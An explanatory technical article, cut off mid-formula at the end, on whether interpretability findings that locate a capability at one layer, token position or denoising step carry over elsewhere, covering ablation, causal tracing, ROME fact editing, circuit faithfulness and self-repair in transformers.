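# Does a capability localized at one stage of computation stay localized elsewhere?

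## What it means to locate a capability in one layer, token position or step

In neural network research, localization is the claim that a small set of a network's parts accounts for something the network does. The word also refers to the procedure for finding those parts. Localization is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training data, but it produces no explanation of how the finished model works. To find out, researchers often start with localization, switching off or swapping a part to see what stops working.

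In interpretability research, a component is a part of a model, such as a whole layer, an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, a single weight or a feature (a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to something recognizable, such as the colour blue). A stage is a point in the computation: a layer, a token position or, in image generators, a denoising step. Researchers usually find a component by measuring at particular stages. Whether the finding carries over to other stages depends a good deal on which stages use the same weights.

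### Layers and token positions

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original model). Each token has a position in the sequence, and each position has its own vector throughout a stack of layers. After the last layer, a language model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

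Inside a layer, attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head computes three smaller vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, and the better the match, the more of the other position's value it copies. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position alone. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons (2,048 in the original transformer), applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the vector's original size. People often describe MLP layers as a store of facts.

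Heads and MLP layers don't overwrite the vector. They add their output to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream, a picture that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector h after layer L as a sum:

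h(L) = h(0) + [attention output + MLP output of layer 1] + … + [attention output + MLP output of layer L]

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, and the formula leaves out some rescaling between layers. Localization is harder than the sum makes it look, because each layer computes its term from the total so far. An experimenter can remove a single term and see what changes, but removing a term in layer 3 also changes what layer 4 and every later layer compute.

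In the transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, each layer applies the same MLP weights at every position in the sequence, and different layers have different weights. Each attention head also uses the same query, key and value matrices at every position, and no two layers share these matrices. The mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, is a partial exception. In this design, a layer holds many small MLPs and a router picks a few of them for each token, so two positions in the same layer may run on different weights from a common pool.

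### Denoising steps

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) trained a network by mixing random amounts of noise into real images and adjusting the network until it could predict the noise. To generate an image, they started with pure noise. The network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts a portion of that prediction, adds a little fresh noise, and feeds the result back into the network. Each pass is a denoising step, and Ho and colleagues ran 1,000 per image. Some newer models generate text in a similar way.

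All 1,000 steps use the same weights. The network receives the step number as an extra input, so it can behave differently at early and late steps. The large-scale features of the image appear first and the details last. Within each step, the network has layers, each with its own weights.

"Elsewhere" has two meanings here. Another layer has different weights, so a finding about layer 5 doesn't show what layer 20 contributes. At another token position or denoising step, the same weights run on different inputs, and it is an open question whether they still perform the same function.

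This matters when someone wants to change the model. An experimenter can switch off a head's output at one position and leave it alone at the others, because each position has its own activations (the numbers the network computes for a given input). Deleting the head's weights removes the head at every position and step, including those where nobody measured anything, but leaves every other layer's weights unchanged.

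### Ablation, patching and circuits

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative to see what the model loses. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other input. Zero is the simplest choice, but as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, it typically puts the network in a state unlike anything it met in training, so part of the damage may come from the strangeness of the zero. Whatever the replacement, the effect of component c at stage s is

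effect(c, s) = M(full model) − M(c ablated at s only)

where M is any score of the behaviour, such as accuracy on a set of arithmetic questions.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used a version of this without the restriction to one stage. They set a head's output to zero and subtracted the model's new accuracy from its old one. In Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, zeroing as few as five heads cut performance on a chosen broad capability by up to 60 percent and left unrelated tasks mostly intact. The accuracy difference doesn't show at which token positions the heads were needed. It can also be negative, as *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports small sets of heads whose ablation improves the model's performance on a task.

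Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. Then comes a run on the Colosseum prompt, during which the experimenter overwrites one activation, say the output of one MLP layer at one position, with the saved Louvre version. If the model now leans towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map. (Causal tracing is a variant that restores clean activations in a run whose subject words the experimenter has blurred with noise.)

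Copying a good activation into a spoiled run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying a spoiled activation into a good run tests whether the behaviour depends on the activation it replaces. Heimersheim and Nanda show with toy cases that the two tests can disagree. If the answer requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone in a spoiled run doesn't recover the answer, because B is still spoiled. If either component is sufficient, spoiling A alone doesn't change the answer, because B still produces it, and an experimenter who ran only that test on each component would wrongly rule out both.

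A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a task. The usual test is faithfulness: ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much performance is left. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, among others, define it as

faithfulness = M(circuit) / M(full model)

If the full model scores 80 percent and the circuit alone scores 72, faithfulness is 0.9. A high value means the circuit is enough for the task on the tested prompts, but the model may not need it, since something outside the circuit might do the job equally well. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this separately. After finding a circuit that was sufficient for a task about animacy (whether a thing is alive), the researchers cut the circuit's 20 highest-ranked connections out of the full model.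 Faithfulness fell below 0.1 in every model, and cutting other sets of 20 had no comparable effect. The heads that Bair and colleagues found are necessary but not sufficient, since performance was poor when the researchers kept those heads and ablated most of the others.

### Three claims in one sentence

Such experiments lead to claims like "layer 2 does addition", which can mean at least three things. The local claim is that the component matters at the measured stage, so effect(c, s) is large. The coverage claim is that the same components also account for the behaviour at the other stages. The removal claim is that removing those components eliminates the behaviour everywhere.

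An invented example shows how much these differ. A small model has three layers, reads three-token prompts such as "17 plus 25", and answers 90 percent of them correctly. Each cell gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the experimenter ablates that layer's MLP at that position only.

| | Position 1 ("17") | Position 2 ("plus") | Position 3 ("25") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
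| Layer 2 | 0 | 60 | 5 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

Ablating the layer 2 MLP at position 2 lowers the score by 60 points, so someone who looks only at that position will locate the capability in layer 2, and this local claim is correct. At position 3, the same MLP with the same weights accounts for only 5 points, while layer 3 accounts for 45, so the coverage claim is false.

Deleting the weights of layer 2's MLP ablates the whole middle row at once. The table doesn't show the result, because it records the effect of ablating one cell at a time and the effects need not add up. (The nine effects already sum to 135 points, more than the 90 available, which can happen when one cell's computation depends on another's.) If the middle row's effects do add, the model loses 65 points and still answers a quarter of the questions. If layer 3 makes up for part of the loss, the model answers more. Later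 components sometimes do this in real models, which is called self-repair. These results also cover only one form of prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the kind of prompt tested, so "the sum of 17 and 25 is" might depend on entirely different cells.

When the stages are layers, the coverage claim has to be about whether some other layer also performs the same function, because layer 3 doesn't contain layer 2's MLP. Another layer may well do so. Barez and colleagues warn that transformers can hold and process the same information in many places depending on the input, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

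The pattern in the grid also appears in real models. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model adds and subtracts clock times, and ablated a set of heads that the task relied on. Restoring the leading head's clean activations at the prompt positions repaired 82 percent of the damage, while restoring them at the answer positions repaired 6 percent. The head has the same weights at every position, but nearly all of its contribution comes at the prompt positions. Quirke also copied the head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt to test whether they carried "addition". This made the answer that addition would give more likely, but copying activations from another subtraction prompt raised its likelihood slightly more, so the experiment gives no reason to think the activations carry "addition".

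Loose wording makes these claims easy to confuse. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. A typical slip is to write "the circuit", which implies there is only one, after an experiment that found a circuit. They attribute this to the field's young vocabulary and don't call the findings unreliable, which seems fair.

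### Storage, appearance, facts and capabilities

Knowledge can have a location in two senses. The weights store it permanently, while activations hold it only as the model processes an input, at some layers and positions before it moves to others. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives an example of the second sense, in which a Llama model does sums with cyclic things such as days of the week. The day comes from the prompt, so the weights don't store it. Up to about layer 17, patching at the day's own token changed which day the model worked with. After that, patching there had no effect, and the paper suggests that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last token. Where an experimenter finds the day therefore depends on which layer they patch.

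Patching maps show where information appears during a computation, but people who want to change a model need to know where it is stored. A common way to confirm that the two locations match is to edit the weights at the spot the map suggests and check that the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) object in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit doesn't show that the spot was necessary or the best choice, because an edit somewhere else might have produced the same change.

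The last distinction is between a fact and a capability. Hase and colleagues study facts written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, is located in, France). A capability is something a model can do across many inputs, such as writing code or solving math word problems. Bair and colleagues use the word only for behaviour that does not rely solely on factual knowledge or memorization. Much of the detailed evidence about location concerns single facts, images or concepts. It would be surprising if a skill that draws on thousands of facts and several kinds of reasoning were easier to localize than one fact about Paris. But the evidence on facts doesn't settle this, and the five-head result is a reason to leave the question open.

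A developer who wants to publish a model's weights without its ability to help make a biological weapon might look for the components behind that ability and delete them. (Researchers call making a trained model lose chosen knowledge or abilities "unlearning".) This plan works only if the removal claim holds. A developer who has shown only the local claim could delete the components, see the score collapse on the original test, and release a model that still gives the dangerous answer when someone words the question differently. Even a 60 percent drop would leave much of a dangerous skill in place. Deleting more heads to be safe could also harm other abilities, since Bair and colleagues found "universal" heads whose loss damages many capabilities at once.

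An alternative is to keep the relevant material out of the training data, which avoids the question of location. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data and showed that filtering can remove knowledge used as a proxy for biohazardous capabilities. Filtering works only if it is done before the model is trained.

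## Facts traced to one set of layers and edited in another

In the best-known attempt to locate knowledge inside a language model, Meng, Bau and colleagues (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022) traced single facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, to MLP layers in the middle of a model. They then rewrote weights in one of those layers so that the model gave a different city. A year later, Hase and colleagues showed that the same kind of edit also works in layers where tracing finds little of the fact, so the successful edit confirmed the tracing less than it had seemed to. They also showed that knowing where a fact's trace is strongest barely helps in deciding where to edit it.

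### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing, a method from Meng and colleagues, runs a model three times on the same prompt. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter saves the activations.
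2. In the noised run, the experimenter adds random numbers to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") and leaves the other words alone. The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter noises the subject again, but at one token position and one layer overwrites the activation with the saved clean one. The later layers compute as usual from there.

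The tracing effect of that activation is the probability it wins back:

tracing effect = p(Seattle, restored run) − p(Seattle, noised run)

Hase and colleagues divide this by the total drop in probability, p(clean) − p(noised), so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If restoring an activation raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, its fractional effect would be 0.5. Repeating the restored run for every position and layer gives a map of these effects.

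Tracing locates facts less precisely than it appears to. Park and Jo (2026) explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that restoring one MLP layer's output does little because each layer contributes only a small amount. Experimenters therefore restore a window of neighbouring layers together, ten in the Space Needle example. In that example, an effect "at layer 5" comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, more than a third of GPT-J's layers. Hase and colleagues used a window of five in most of their experiments.

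Meng and colleagues averaged the maps of 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. A second strong site was in the last layers at the prompt's last token, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

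### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues hypothesized from these averages that when the model reaches the end of a subject's name, MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve what the model learned about that subject in training, and that attention heads in later layers copy this information to the end of the prompt. To test this, they designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which edits a single fact by changing one weight matrix.

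ROME treats the expanded vector inside an MLP layer as a key k that identifies the subject. The matrix W, which brings the vector back to its original size, turns the key into a value v, the layer's output. W therefore acts as a lookup table, with Wk = v. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention heads. Editing the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris takes three steps.

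1. ROME finds the key k* by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the expanded vectors at the name's last token.
2. It finds the value v* by gradient descent, searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's real output. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It writes the pair into the matrix:

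new W = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C summarizes the keys that the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text, and it keeps the edit's effect on other keys small. Multiplying the new W by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*. The added term is a column times a row (a "rank-one" matrix), so it can change the layer's output along only one direction.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts they compiled. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in essentially all cases on the edited wording and in 96.4 percent on paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. They also tried editing at each combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last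 token of the subject, and those at layer 18, close to the peak of the averaged traces, carried over best to paraphrases. A follow-up method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several neighbouring layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

Step 2 doesn't require the layer to have held the old fact, though. The search looks for any vector that makes the rest of the network output "Paris", and it may find one in a layer that had no part in producing "Seattle".

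### Edits that succeed in the wrong layers

Average results for tracing and editing can peak at the same layers even if the two aren't linked for individual facts, so Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact. From a tenth of CounterFact, they kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, since tracing a fact makes sense only if the model has it. ROME usually edits layer 6 of GPT-J, and both ROME and MEMIT edit successfully within layers 4 to 9. But many of the 652 traces peaked outside that range, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

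They edited the facts with ROME at nine layers, from the first to the last, and gave each edit a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5, half of the possible gain.

Across the 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6 was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, they should have been easier to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

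Hase and colleagues then tested how well the edited layer and the tracing effect predict the rewrite score. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for. An R² of 0 percent is no better than guessing the average score every time, and 100 percent is a perfect prediction. The layer alone gave an R² of 94.7 percent, the tracing effect alone gave 1.6 percent, and the two together gave 94.8 percent, so the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer already accounted for.

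Much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the failure of edits at layer 28, the last layer tested, since ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every other tested layer. Where nearly every edit succeeds, there is also little variation for tracing to predict. Scores on paraphrased prompts are a fairer test, because the choice of layer accounts for only 27.9 percent of their variation. Adding the tracing effect raised that to 30.3 percent, a gain too small to guide the choice of layer. The conclusion also held with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a different localization method that sets activations to zero. It held even for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect location to matter.

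Inserting a false fact may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the editing problem, each with four methods (ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary training restricted to one layer or to five). For each variant, the table gives the largest gain in R² from adding the tracing effect as a predictor alongside the layer. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

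| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Largest gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original) | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make likely the answer the model gives when the subject is noised | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when the subject is noised | 3.2 |

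Fact Forcing has no practical use. Hase and colleagues designed it to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with the same noised input and the same aim of restoring the right answer. It was the only task where they considered the link between tracing and editing a success, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. Fact Erasure is the relevant task for anyone who hopes to remove knowledge, and the gain from tracing on that task was practically zero with both ROME and MEMIT.

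### Why an edit can work where the trace is weak

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A large enough addition to the residual stream at layer 6 can outweigh "Seattle" information that enters at layer 16. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and training happened to use some of them. They find this suggestion puzzling, because arbitrarily reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it ought to matter where information enters. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact, on the grounds that reordering layers changes little. Both papers cite the same 2021 study of the language model BERT, by Zhao and colleagues, for these opposite premises.

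*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) shows that a rank-one edit is roughly equivalent to activation patching along a single direction. If an early component passes information to a late one through the residual stream, the MLP layers between them probably all contain a direction that can change this information, even if those layers don't normally use it. Edits to a fact should then work in any of those layers, whether or not that layer recalls it.

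Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give one example in *KnowledgeDebugger* that fits the idea of an override, though it is only an illustration. They converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into a ranking of next tokens after every layer to see when an answer emerges. For "Elon Musk was born in", a first hint of South Africa entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old birthplace in the model's normal lookup, the new one should have emerged at about the same depth as the old.

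A defender of causal tracing can reply that tracing measures where information about the Space Needle passes during a run, while editing measures where a change of weights alters the answer, so the two places need not coincide. Hase and colleagues say much the same and don't regard tracing as discredited. But this difference in what is measured can't fully explain the results, because Fact Forcing removes most of it and the tracing effect still adds only about 3 points. Accepting the reply also means giving up successful edits as evidence that the trace found the right place, which is how Meng and colleagues had used them.

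Tracing seems to give the right token position. Park and Jo repeated the comparison in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens over several denoising steps and can read the prompt in both directions. The traced location and the most effective edits were again both at the last token of the subject, in early-to-middle layers. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, and Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them out.

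Causal tracing can find a decent layer for editing facts in a model, but it is a poor guide to the best layer for a particular fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of three models and compared using each fact's own best layer with using one fixed layer for all. The fixed layer was nearly as good in most cases, usually with over 95 percent of rewrites correct. In the weakest case, a set of biographies in GPT-2 XL, 82.6 percent of rewrites were correct at the fixed layer, compared with 89.0 percent when each fact had its own layer and 68.9 percent at a layer chosen by causal tracing. The good layers were also at different depths in different models. Tracing still did better than picking a layer at random, and *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that traced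 layers in a Gemma model beat the last three layers on four of five measures, though by less than half a point on three of those four.

Researchers still use tracing to pick layers. *Moir* (2026) does so for six models. In one, Qwen3, the traced peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant). Rewording the prompt can also move the peak. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. They checked only a handful of prompts, but if the traced layer depends on the wording, it is hard to treat that layer as the place where the model stores the fact.

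Nobody knows exactly what real models' training data contained, so Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, invented the data. They trained a six-layer model with 31 million parameters on artificial facts about 120,000 subjects, each with six relations, in an invented vocabulary. Activation patching gave almost the same map for all six relations, although the relations had nothing to do with each other. At the subject's token, the map highlighted the first MLP layer, which was also the best place for a ROME edit. The map was a worse guide for ordinary fine-tuning. Training the MLP or the attention part of any single layer was enough to change a fact, and the last layers, which the map had not highlighted at the subject's token, did best at keeping other facts intact. The best location therefore depended on the editing method as well as on the model, which counts against the idea that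 editing reveals where a fact is stored. A six-layer model trained on artificial sentences is very different from a commercial one, but uncertainty about the training data can't explain these results.

### The best edit at a random location

The edits so far concerned single facts. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked how much a successful edit proves about location, using a broader behaviour: answering truthfully when a question often misleads people. They started with an earlier method, inference-time intervention, which trains a simple classifier on each attention head's output to separate true answers from false ones. The method then selects the heads where the classifier does best and adds a fixed vector to their outputs as the model generates text. In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, changing 16 selected heads made answers more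 truthful.

Wang and Veitch first applied the same method to 16 heads chosen at random, and repeated this 16 times. The selected heads did far better, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. But this comparison might show only that the method produces poor edits for most heads. The method computes its vectors from the same activations that it uses to select the heads, so a head on which the classifier does badly may also get a badly estimated vector.

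The fair comparison is between the best possible edit at each location, so Wang and Veitch needed a way of finding it. They borrowed a training objective called IPO, which developers normally use to align a whole model. It takes pairs of answers, one truthful and one not, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second by a set amount. To confine the training to chosen heads, they allowed only a rank-one change in each layer:

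new residual stream = old residual stream + (a · o) W b

Here o holds the outputs of all the layer's heads, W is the matrix that maps them into the residual stream, and training adjusts a and b. The vector b determines what the edit adds, and Wang and Veitch kept it at zero except in the chosen heads' entries. The number a · o determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input.

With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training with no restriction on the heads, but random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Without that comparison, the first result would have been about the strongest evidence for a location that editing could provide. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 heads one at a time, and 5 of them, none of which had stood out under the classifier, also matched the unrestricted training.

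A successful edit therefore proves that one can change the behaviour from that place, but little more. To support a claim about location, the edit would have to beat the best edit at other places. The first experiment shows that comparing the selected heads with random ones can mislead when the edits are poor. The selected heads may still be special in some way, since they kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

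A "single-head" edit is less local than its name suggests, because the restriction applies to b but not to a, so the edit still adjusts its strength using every head in the layer. More importantly, Wang and Veitch added a behaviour rather than removing one. They showed that many heads can each make a model more truthful, but not that the model could lose any of them and stay as truthful as before. Only ablation tests that, and a developer who wants to delete a dangerous ability needs to know which parts the ability depends on.

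### The original fact after the edit

If an edit overrides a fact without replacing it, the old fact should still be somewhere in the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for it in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters after edits with ROME and MEMIT. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the edited matrix, which keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. The mask was trained to make the original answer more likely than the edited one while removing few weights and preserving the model's other behaviour. They trained one mask per model and editing method on thousands of different edits, so it couldn't be tailored to any single fact.

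In GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10 percent of the edited layer's weights reversed 82 percent of the ROME edits not used to train it, meaning that the model again preferred the original answer. In 77 percent of cases, the model's top answer was the same as before the edit. Across the three models and both methods, the masks reversed 68 to 82 percent of edits not used in training. Without a mask, the edited models almost never preferred the original answer. A mask can only delete weights, and these deletions worked for facts not used in training, so the masks can hardly have supplied the answers themselves, and the facts must have survived the edit.

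Holmov and colleagues also studied how edits override the original facts. At the layer that ROME edited in GPT-2 XL, the MLP's contribution to the answer was about 35 times as large for an edited fact as for an original one. Attention in later layers then picked up this signal and amplified it, while the later MLP layers behaved much as they had before. They conclude that edits work by capturing attention, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it. The suppression is well supported, but the special role of attention is less certain, because in GPT-2 XL the mask removes both the oversized MLP signal and the attention that follows it, so the experiment doesn't separate the two. When they kept the mask on during editing, the success rate of new ROME edits fell from 98 to 38 percent, so the weights it deletes matter for most edits but evidently not all.

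The experiment doesn't show where the old fact survives. It might be in other layers, as the override idea suggests, or in the 90 percent of the edited matrix that the mask leaves in place. The location makes little difference to someone who wants the knowledge gone, because anyone with a copy of the published weights could use a mask to recover it. ROME was not designed to erase knowledge, so methods designed for that need their own tests, as do questions that reach an edited fact in two steps.

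*Behemoth* contains one such test. In one version of the artificial data, the answer for a subject's first relation always determined the answer for its second, as if every person's country determined their passport. Iofinova and Alistarh fine-tuned the whole model to forget the first relation by training it to give the same answer for every subject, which it did almost perfectly. But when asked about the second relation, the model still gave nearly all of the original answers, and anyone could work out the first relation's answers from those.

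## Circuits whose ablated parts are replaced by later layers

The editing experiments did not show which parts of a model a behaviour depends on. Researchers usually test this with ablation, but ablation can also mislead, because later layers sometimes make up for much of what the ablated part did. The best-studied example is a circuit that picks the right name to finish a sentence.

### The name-moving circuit in GPT-2 small

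Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They called the task indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. They measured performance in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3 percent of the time.

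The circuit they found has 26 heads, and its main path has three steps.

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

There are three name movers, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Two "negative name movers" in layers 10 and 11 instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

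Although the name movers write the answer, ablating all three reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which contain no information about the right answer. They then searched the damaged model for heads that affected the output and found eight whose contribution now mattered, which they called backup name movers.

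These eight heads vary more than their name suggests. Wang and colleagues included heads above a 2 percent threshold, which they describe as arbitrary. Four behave much like name movers, but others copy both names or favour "John". Two are in layer 9, the same layer as two of the name movers, so the ablation can't change their outputs. After the ablation, the negative name movers lowered the right answer's score less than before, and one of them began to raise it.

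### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the right answer, with every other component held at its original output. Its total effect is the change in that logit when an experimenter ablates the component and lets all later layers recompute. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

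self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In a hypothetical model with two heads, head A adds 3 to the right answer's score. Head B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2 when A is ablated.

| Ablated | A adds | B adds | Score | Cost of the ablation |
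|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Head A has a direct effect of 3, but ablating it alone causes a loss of only 1, so self-repair is 2. Someone who tests the heads one at a time will conclude that A matters a little and B not at all. Adding the two separate losses predicts a loss of 1 from ablating both heads, but the actual loss is 3.

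Single ablations can't distinguish B from a head that never does anything, because ablating either one alone has no effect on performance. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. If a backup is perfectly dormant, its activations, its gradients and the effect of ablating it alone can all be identical to those of an irrelevant component. The two differ only after A is ablated, when ablating B lowers performance by 2 and ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

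Faithfulness doesn't reveal B either. A circuit consisting of A alone scores 3, just like the full model, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M and compares the results:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. In the invented model, removing A leaves the circuit with 0 and the full model with 2, so the incompleteness is 2. The real circuit, backup heads included, reached 87 percent of the model's logit difference when everything else was off. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues searched for the worst ones. They found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. Even this carefully studied circuit doesn't predict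 what the model will do after some ablations.

### How much later layers make up for

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so that a network with spares does better. *The Hydra Effect*, from Google DeepMind, showed that backups can appear without it. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout and ablated whole attention layers, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. In the example prompts, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

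When a layer in the middle of the network was ablated, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect accounted for 92 percent of the variation in compensation. The compensation for that layer came from late MLP layers, with almost none from attention heads. These MLP layers normally lower the leading answer's score, which *The Hydra Effect* calls erasure, and they lowered it less when the attention layer was ablated.

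Erasure can produce the same self-repair figure as a backup. Suppose that head A adds 3 to the score and a later MLP layer always subtracts two thirds of whatever A adds. The intact score is 1, and ablating A brings it to 0. The drop is 1 and self-repair is 2, as in the table, but here the model has lost its whole score for the answer. A high self-repair figure therefore doesn't show that the behaviour survives, so one has to look at the score itself.

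Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, but Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on general text, using up to a million tokens per model, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and looked mainly at the 2 percent of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and very uneven. A model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all on another. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and identified two that contribute.

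One is the normalization layer just before the output, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The divisor shrinks to S′, and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

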